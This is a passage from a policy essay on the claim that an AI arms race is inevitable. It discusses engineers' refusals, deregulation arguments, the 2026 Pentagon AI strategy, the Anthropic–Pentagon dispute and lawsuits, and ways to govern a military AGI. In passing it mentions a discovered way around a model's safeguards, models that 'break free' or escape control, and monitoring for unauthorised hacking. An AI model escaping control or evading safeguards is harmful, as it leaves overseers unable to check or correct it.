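There is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb, which the United States tested less than seven months later. It was also unlikely to influence his colleagues, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos told him not to discuss his reasons. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. A secret AGI project could silence its critics in the same way, and so remove one of the main benefits that Glover sees in refusing on principle.

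Over the following decades, however, Rotblat's refusal may have made a considerable difference. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce nuclear danger. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Even so, 40 years after leaving Los Alamos, he said he could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

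### When engineers refuse together

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven. They anticipated the argument that other companies would do the work anyway, and wrote that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement did not make the work any less risky for Google. Google let its contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons.

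The Pentagon found other suppliers, including Palantir, and Maven kept growing. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. The employees changed their company's conduct for several years, but they did not stop Maven.

A company can easily replace one engineer who resigns, but it would struggle to replace thousands at once, especially when few people know how to train a frontier model. Glover describes "spirals", in which each person's choice makes others more likely to follow. He admits that usually nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will start. An engineer therefore can't be sure that her refusal is useless, even though it may not start a spiral.

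Resignations also have a downside, because if everyone with scruples leaves a military project, less scrupulous people will do the work. An engineer who stayed might insist on better checks before a strike. This is a good reason to stay only if she has the authority to insist and isn't just expected to do as she is told. She could also refuse particular uses without rejecting all military work, as Anthropic did when it turned down the Pentagon's terms.

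### A duty to arm democracies?

Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that engineers have a duty to help defend the United States, including with AI weapons. They say that Silicon Valley owes much of its success to the country, and that the country's enemies will not wait for Americans to finish debating. Palantir earns money from military work. Altman and Amodei make a related argument about AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that both think a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Amodei hopes that democracies could turn their lead in AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991".

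This argument is stronger than the older chemist's, because the "someone else" is now a hostile government. If all American engineers refused, no other democracy could easily take their country's place, and China might gain an advantage. But the argument is weaker for an individual engineer, because if another American would do her job just as well, her refusal does not leave the country less safe.

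An engineer might still owe her country a fair share of the work. Glover accepts this argument when one person stops helping to push a car, because the others have to push harder. He rejects it for voting, because one person staying at home doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, replies that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. Karp and Zamiska can use that reply, but it doesn't settle which work the engineer should do. She could also do her share by protecting her country's power grid or its military communications.

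A duty to defend democracy is a reason to build AGI only if AGI would defend it, and a race could lead to war or loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a moral case for racing has to show that the whole world, not just the United States, would be much better off if the United States won. That is plausible if the alternative is permanent domination by a dictatorship, but it assumes that the American government would remain answerable to its citizens once it had overwhelming power. A Chinese engineer who feared American domination could also feel a duty to race. If that engineer and an American counterpart both act on their beliefs, the race will go ahead, even if one of them is badly mistaken about which country is more dangerous.

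### Would a rival's AGI be a supreme emergency?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer asks whether a country facing disaster may break even the rule against attacking civilians. He borrows Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency", and his main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it had few other ways to fight the Nazis. According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Walzer's conditions are that the country is the victim of aggression, that it is about to lose the war, and that defeat would be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights.

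Fear of a rival's AGI currently meets at most one of the three conditions. Domination by a dictatorship with AGI might well be catastrophic enough, but training a model is not an act of aggression, and a country with a secure nuclear deterrent is not about to be defeated because its rival has better software.

Supporters of racing can object that Britain could still fight back when the danger was close, whereas a country that waited for its rival to finish AGI might have no chance to respond. This difference is serious if AGI would be decisive. But if a country could claim an emergency because of what a rival might build in a few years, the exception would cover almost any weapons programme. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, a chapter by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, considers whether a country's enemies could use the same exception. If Washington could invoke it because China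 might build AGI, Beijing could invoke it because the United States is ahead, and might then claim a right to bomb American data centres along with the towns around them.

Building AGI does not by itself break the laws of war, so a company with good reason to think its system was safe would not need Walzer's exception. But a company that saw a serious chance of its system killing people worldwide would need something like it, because it would be risking the lives of billions of people who threaten nobody, many of them in countries outside the rivalry. It would also have to show that racing was likely to prevent a disaster rather than cause one.

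Walzer thought that an emergency could justify bombing cities only while the emergency lasted. In his view, Britain's emergency had passed long before the bombing of German cities reached its height. By then, the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany. But Britain had already built its bomber fleet and went on using it. A government that started an AGI project in an emergency would also find it hard to stop once the danger had passed.

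## How does the inevitability claim affect who makes the rules?

The inevitability claim makes safety rules harder to pass, because opponents can argue that each one would help a rival. It also gives influence to companies and security officials, who know most about the supposed race and often have a stake in it. Several American states and the European Union have still adopted binding rules on AI, and some developers have asked for such rules.

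### How a rule becomes a cost

How legislators judge a safety rule depends on what kind of race they think they are in. Suppose a law would require six weeks of independent tests before a company could release a new model. Legislators would normally weigh the harm the tests might prevent against the drawbacks of waiting. But if they believe that the United States is three months ahead of China and that whoever finishes first will dominate the other, they would expect the tests to use up nearly half the lead, and would think few rules worth that. If the armed forces would take five years to put the model to use, however, six weeks of tests would add only about 2% to the delay.

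Outsiders can check only some claims about who is leading in AI. Independent groups such as Epoch AI compare released models, so Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, goes too far in arguing that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning and that the figures therefore come from people who profit from them. But these groups depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and only intelligence agencies are likely to know much about secret Chinese projects. A legislator who wants to know whether a rule would make the country lose its lead may therefore have to ask the companies that would have to follow it.

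Promises about AGI are especially hard to check. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that AGI has no agreed definition or fixed date, so its promoters can keep attracting money and attention for years without being proved wrong. In his account, these promoters make one future look unavoidable, treat regulation as obsolete and present private companies as the rightful guardians of the technology. The paper is theoretical and does not measure the effect of these promises on any law. Predictions that AGI will cause a disaster cannot be tested yet either.

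### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines how talk of an arms race works as an argument against rules. He calls the resulting belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that the national security benefits of moving faster outweigh any risk that safety rules could reduce, so states should postpone the rules until they have an unassailable lead. Abiri asks whether giving up rules would make a country in a race any safer, without arguing about whether there is a race.

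In the United States, he finds some version of this belief in both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style regulations. Democrats have more often argued that well-designed rules would help America lead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the arms race to China.

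In China, President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. When the government issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft and relaxed a demand that the output be accurate. It kept security assessments and the requirement to respect "core socialist values". Abiri sees this as a narrower version of the American pattern, with Beijing removing rules that slow development but keeping political control. He admits that he infers the government's motives from public statements and successive drafts, because its internal debates are secret. An ordinary wish for economic growth could explain the same changes.

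Abiri argues that the case for giving up rules depends on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them.

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than the hurry takes away.

He counters the first with ratings from a popular website where users compare chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures show how quickly ideas spread, but they probably understate the remaining gap. Scores on the test cannot exceed 100%, so the gap narrows as both countries approach the maximum, and a chatbot that users prefer may not be much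 use to an army.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. After Congress set deadlines for American drug reviews and charged companies fees to pay for them, the typical review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but it doesn't show that a review is faster than no review. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chose which firms to admit and may have chosen the most promising. Abiri has a stronger case when he says that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one.

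He thinks the third assumption fails at every stage. Fewer safeguards would soon make propaganda and cyberattacks easier, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead states to deploy AGI they could not control. For example, the United States might stop requiring laboratories to check who was ordering dangerous DNA, and China might relax its own checks to keep up. Terrorists could then exploit either country's system, and the disease they made could spread to both. Each government would have weakened its rules to protect itself from the other, but both would be less safe. Abiri's title compares this to mutually assured destruction.

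Rapid copying is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If China can match an American model within months, strict American rules will not protect Americans from a dangerous model built in China. His argument therefore supports shared rules more strongly than national ones, though national rules would still help against accidents and misuse at home.

### What companies told the government

In March 2025 AI companies answered a White House request for ideas for what became the AI Action Plan, and Abiri quotes several of their replies. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state laws could weaken competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to "identify and eliminate regulatory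 and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and warned that developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough electricity.

Not all of these requests were for less oversight, since Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. The replies also cannot show how much influence the companies had, because Trump's administration needed little persuading. In January he had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership.

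Companies used the argument before AGI became a political subject. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a reply for senators who raised the idea of breaking up Facebook, which was that doing so would "strengthen Chinese companies". Facebook's size had little to do with an AI race.

### "Speed wins"

The military AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 is the clearest example of a government taking the race for granted. The Department of War (2026) tells commanders to expect a race in military AI "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The strategy uses the phrase "the AI arms race" in a paragraph about making software components easy to replace. Singh observes that it never argues that the race exists and treats it as a fact beyond anyone's control. Hegseth said that month that America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race",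 according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*.

The strategy turns this belief into instructions. The Pentagon's AI office must get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a main criterion when choosing a supplier. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

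The 30-day deadline leaves little time to discover how a new model behaves. METR thinks a full inquiry into an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could take weeks or months. The board also changes who decides whether a precaution applies. Its purpose is to remove obstacles, and it can now waive safety rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself, but not rules that Congress has put into law. In *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, Annett and Giordano also see the department's rapid adoption of AI as a change in who has the authority to decide.

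There is a good case for much of the strategy. Armies compete to adopt AI, and the Pentagon's slow purchasing can leave troops with software years out of date. Some of the rules the board removes will be useless paperwork. But the six pages do not mention AGI, so they are evidence of a race to adopt existing AI. A reader would need the classified annex to know whether the department has wider aims.

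### The White House and the accord

The Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan recommended keeping federal AI funds away from states with burdensome AI rules and, as Chalfant (2026) notes in *Debatable*, urged the Pentagon to "aggressively adopt" the technology. It also supported some precautions, calling for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models. Trump went further against state AI laws in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

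The executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term "super intelligence" but gave companies no safety duties. Its statement of purpose, printed by Hindustan Times, praises the technology's "limitless opportunities" and mentions no dangers. On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

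The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. Listed American companies also choose their own financial auditors, but the law requires the audit and a regulator oversees the auditors. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

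Still, the companies agreed to outside checks that most industries would resist, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, Democratic Senator Mark Warner objected that companies were warning of technology advancing faster than its safeguards, and the president had responded by renaming it and asking them to regulate themselves.

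Trump has given the race as one reason he prefers self-policing. ETV Bharat's *'AI కాదు- ఇకపై SI'* (2026) reports that he said there would be one winner and one loser, with no second place, and that the United States did not need to work with Beijing while it was clearly ahead. Yet his government had announced an AI dialogue with China days earlier. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. If the force relies on secret intelligence, Congress and the public will find it harder to check its reasons.

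The administration can regulate firmly when it wants to. According to Masnick (2026), it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models in June 2026 after learning of a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that the White House was preparing secret safety measures with companies in August, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, describe a policy driven "more by whim and influence than an articulated set of principles". The US government still exercises some control over AI, but talk of a race has favoured private bargains and sudden orders from the president's staff over general laws that Congress debates in public.

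### Replies to calls for a slowdown

When Dario Amodei called in September for a slower pace, defence officials responded by citing the AI race. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said the United States must not lose it, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, which cites Politico. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, warned against "unilateral disarmament". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Trump dismissed opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that American restrictions would benefit China.

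Stanley's objection applies to some proposals better than others. On 23 September, the day he spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. The objection to that bill is fair, because an American law could not stop Chinese developers. But Sanders also wants Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, and Amodei's plan includes global cooperation. An agreement that binds both countries would not be unilateral, although it might fail for other reasons.

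Some members of Congress reject the idea that safety rules weaken the armed forces. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that an AI that escapes control and damages computer systems is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to anyone else. Népszava reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked Congress to pass new AI rules without delay.

### Rules that passed anyway

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state regulation from the bill, even though many of those senators spoke of beating China. Illinois barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy that August. In September California passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, within days of Trump's order against state AI laws. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

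The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so a government outside the race can still make rules for the companies in it. But the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, partly out of concern for European competitiveness.

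Some developers have supported binding rules. Anthropic endorsed the California law before it passed. OpenAI, which had proposed a voluntary partnership in 2025, called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, Reuters reported. A national law might suit OpenAI if it replaced the state laws the company dislikes, and large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor. Even so, a company that believed any rule would make China win the race would have no reason to ask for one.

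These laws show that regulation is possible during a race, but they also suggest that the race affects which rules pass. The California and New York laws mainly require developers to disclose information, which takes little time away from building models. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take specified precautions before training their largest models. No American state has limited how capable a model may be.

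### When a rule does weaken a country

Supporters of racing are right that some restrictions help a rival. In July 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. Officials at the National Security Agency argued that losing Anthropic's Mythos would make it much harder to find and repair weaknesses in American military systems. China would have kept looking for those weaknesses. One recently departed official compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament", according to Hindustan Times. The Pentagon eased its order about a month later. The restriction came from the Pentagon, not a safety law, but a badly written law could do the same damage.

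Regulatory delays can also affect competition between companies. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment, according to research cited by Abiri. The best American models are estimated to be about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so a similar delay in the United States could erase the American lead. The example also weakens the claim that China imposes no such delays on its own companies.

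Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, citing research that found the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. AI companies could face similar costs if 50 states each required a different safety test. But that is a reason for Congress to write one good national test. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, it will remove their protections along with the duplication.

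### How to recognise a sincere security argument

Someone worried about security should be able to say which rule would cause a delay, how long the delay would last and what the rival could do in that time. The officials who defended Mythos came close by naming a tool and the work that would suffer without it, which a legislator can investigate. OpenAI's warning that state laws could undermine national security was much vaguer, so a legislator can do little except trust the company.

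People who believe this argument should also accept it when it costs them money. A company that wants fewer safety tests because China is close behind should want to spend heavily on protecting its models from Chinese spies. A chip maker that takes the danger seriously should at least explain why it wants to sell to China. An AI developer's support for export controls is weaker evidence that it believes the argument, since limits on chip sales hurt its Chinese competitors. Masnick, a critic of the administration, says that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when Trump restricted Anthropic's. If he is right, they probably objected to Biden rather than to restrictions.

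These tests can't show whether a warning is true, because sincere people can be wrong and a company can profit from a true warning. They only help a legislator decide how much to accept on trust. Where possible, she should ask for evidence that someone without a stake can examine. For example, a government laboratory could test unreleased models confidentially.

She can also ask when a suspended rule would return. Abiri sums up the case for giving up rules as "win first, tidy up later", but the Pentagon says in its strategy that it expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future". A government that intends to restore its rules could name a date, or a lead over China, that would trigger their return.

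## Who would control a military AGI?

In the United States, commanders would decide how to use a military AGI, while the company that trained it might decide what it would refuse to do. The Pentagon and Anthropic have argued over this division of control since 2025, and the Pentagon has mostly got its way. A government AGI project would leave companies with no say, but would also make it harder for anyone to refuse an order or tell a court about it.

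### Two limits on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, so it relied on the contract.

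In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required a similar clause in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic had begun with 25 pages of restrictions, according to a New York Times report described by Hindustan Times, but it gave up everything except the two limits.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to attack targets without human control. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can, for example, buy phone location data from private brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could use this data to follow only a few people, but an AI might follow millions, and Congress has never decided whether to allow that.

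The Pentagon answered that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons. It offered to acknowledge these rules in writing, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic rejected the offer, saying the attached legal language would let the military disregard the limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

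### From ultimatum to ban

When Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential, a contradiction that the California court later held against the government.

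Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon later limited the contractor ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The US government had used such measures against foreign companies like Huawei, but apparently never against an American one.

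Removing Claude took much longer than banning it. American forces used it in the strikes on Iran that began that weekend. On 6 March a Pentagon memo gave commanders 180 days to remove it from systems including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A second memo in April moved the deadline to 29 September and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

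On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find all Anthropic products in their systems by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. The Pentagon later eased a similar Air Force order on weapons and control systems, but the litigation could still reverse that change, according to Hindustan Times.

Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, kept testing Anthropic's Mythos. It used the model to look for weaknesses in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In the autumn a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 20 November Michael said only that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the tasks Anthropic refused, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*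 (2026). Neither statement makes clear whether the NSA has stopped its tests.

In the same interview Michael described much wider restrictions, saying that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battle-management software. The California court found that the company had insisted on only two limits in the talks, so Michael may have been describing its ordinary commercial terms.

### Two courts, two laws

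Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

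On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

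Both rulings can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

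The case could matter a great deal for AGI because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the appeals ruling stands, the Pentagon could exclude any developer whose model might refuse a task that the department considers lawful and necessary, even if the developer had good reasons for the refusal and had no access to the model after delivery. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

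### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Elon Musk's xAI also signed in February, and Google and Microsoft followed a few months later, according to NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*.

OpenAI's terms look surprisingly similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its deal with the Pentagon, and the two sides amended it within days. OpenAI then said that the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of people in the United States or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes as Pentagon Acts* (2026). OpenAI also said that the government should not have labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the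 memo's tone.

The Pentagon may have accepted these limits because they repeat existing law and policy, much like the compromise it offered Anthropic. If so, they would protect people only until the law or policy changed. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The department wrote that directive and can rewrite it, while a separate promise in a contract would remain in force.

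Google's and xAI's contracts presumably contain the lawful-use clause, since Hegseth made it compulsory. He also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. So the Pentagon lost a model it valued when Anthropic refused, but it still had AI from other suppliers, with weaker limits or none beyond those set by law.

### Who should decide how force is used?

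Elected governments should decide how their country uses force, because voters can remove a president who starts a foolish war but have no say over the head of an AI company. The Pentagon said in March that it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A general planning a rescue, for example, needs to know beforehand whether the software will perform its tasks.

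A supplier should also be free to refuse work it considers dangerous or wrong. A printing company, for example, should not have to produce propaganda for the army just because printing it is legal. A manufacturer may also know more than its customer about what its product can safely do. A helicopter maker can warn that its engines fail in extreme cold without claiming control over the air force. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind. Its objection to surveillance was more political, and a government can fairly say that Congress should decide such questions.

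These principles are compatible as long as the government has a choice of suppliers. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department replace Claude. Hegseth went further when he tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A company would go too far in the other direction if it sold the army a model with a hidden off switch, but Anthropic had no such switch.

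AGI could make the two principles much harder to reconcile. If only one company had it, the government could not turn to a competitor, so that company's refusal would deny the country a capability that might decide a war. Few presidents would tolerate this. A company might also find it easier to refuse if the Pentagon was a small part of its business. Anthropic went public in November 2026, valued at almost $2 trillion, despite the ban. The more decisive people expect AGI to be, the more likely a government is to take control of it, which is also when a company's refusal could matter most.

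### Four ways to organise control

A state could obtain a military AGI from private developers under contract, direct those developers without owning them, build its own, or share a project with allies.

| | Who could give orders | Who could refuse | What a legislature or court could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers under contract | Commanders, within the contract's terms | The company and its staff | Budgets, contracts and evidence from lawsuits |
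| Partial state direction | The president, through the company's managers | Staff, and the company if a court agrees | The legal orders, unless they are secret |
| Government project | The president and the project's head | Officials, officers and scientists, at the cost of their jobs | What the executive shows to cleared legislators and judges |
| Allied project | A board of governments | Any member with a veto or a vital site | What several governments agree to release |

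Contracts leave the most people able to refuse, and a company with enough money can sue the government. Anthropic's lawsuit put its emails with Michael on the record and showed that the government's entire case for the measures Lin reviewed was in a four-page memorandum. But judges are reluctant to overrule a defence secretary in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the ban during what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A contract also does little to expose abuses if, as with Claude, the company cannot see how the army uses its model.

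Partial direction would leave a company's managers in place but let the government overrule them on important matters. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies fill government orders before others. It is unclear whether the act could force a developer to remove limits from an AI model, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat and no court had to decide. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers, so it could attach conditions. In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a developer that refused could hardly expect a court to protect it.

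This arrangement can make responsibility hard to trace. If a model does something illegal, its managers can say they followed orders, while officials can say the company designed it. The arrangement may still be the most likely outcome in the short term, because it lets a government gain considerable control without running an AI laboratory.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal is closer to partial government direction than to nationalisation, although it sounds like the latter. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give the AI industry a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would serve the project first. These recommendations did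 not settle who would own the finished system or who could refuse an order to use it.

A president who wanted to take over an AI company would probably need Congress to authorize it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Congress would therefore have the most influence over a government AGI project at the beginning, when it could decide who ran the project and what they had to report.

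Congress might see very little of a military AGI project after funding it. It paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, and most members did not know what they were paying for. As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated war spending, but in 1943 he agreed not to look into a huge plant being built in Washington State to make plutonium. He learned the details of the bomb only after he became president.

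Congress had more oversight of atomic weapons after the Second World War than during it. A 1946 law put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a joint committee of both houses, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". A similar committee could oversee AGI, provided it had its own technical staff and could test the system itself. Otherwise, its members would have to trust what the project's staff told them about the AGI's abilities.

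A government project would have advantages. It could protect the model better against foreign spies, would not need to make a profit, and would answer to an elected official. But employees with security clearances can go to prison for revealing secrets, and the government can ask a judge to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. A scientist who objected could resign, as Joseph Rotblat did, but might not be free to say why.

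### Would allies be a check?

The Manhattan Project was also an allied project. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Most members of Congress did not know about this secret agreement when Congress stopped the government from sharing the technology in 1946. Britain gave up its veto in 1948 and built its own bomb. The leaders' promise did not protect Britain, the junior partner, for long, partly because the most important facilities were in the United States.

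Members of an allied AGI project would need a treaty approved by their legislatures and some physical control over the system. They could encrypt the model's files so that no country could run it without keys held by others, or place essential data centres on different continents. They could base their voting rules on those of Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964. The American member began with 61% of the votes, but the most important decisions needed some support from other members, so the United States could neither act alone nor be outvoted.

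More vetoes would also slow decisions, and a member might secretly train a copy. An allied project would still guard against misuse better than a purely national one, because a president who attempted it would have to deceive or defy foreign governments as well as his own officials. Including rivals such as China would add the problems of a worldwide project.

### What lawful means

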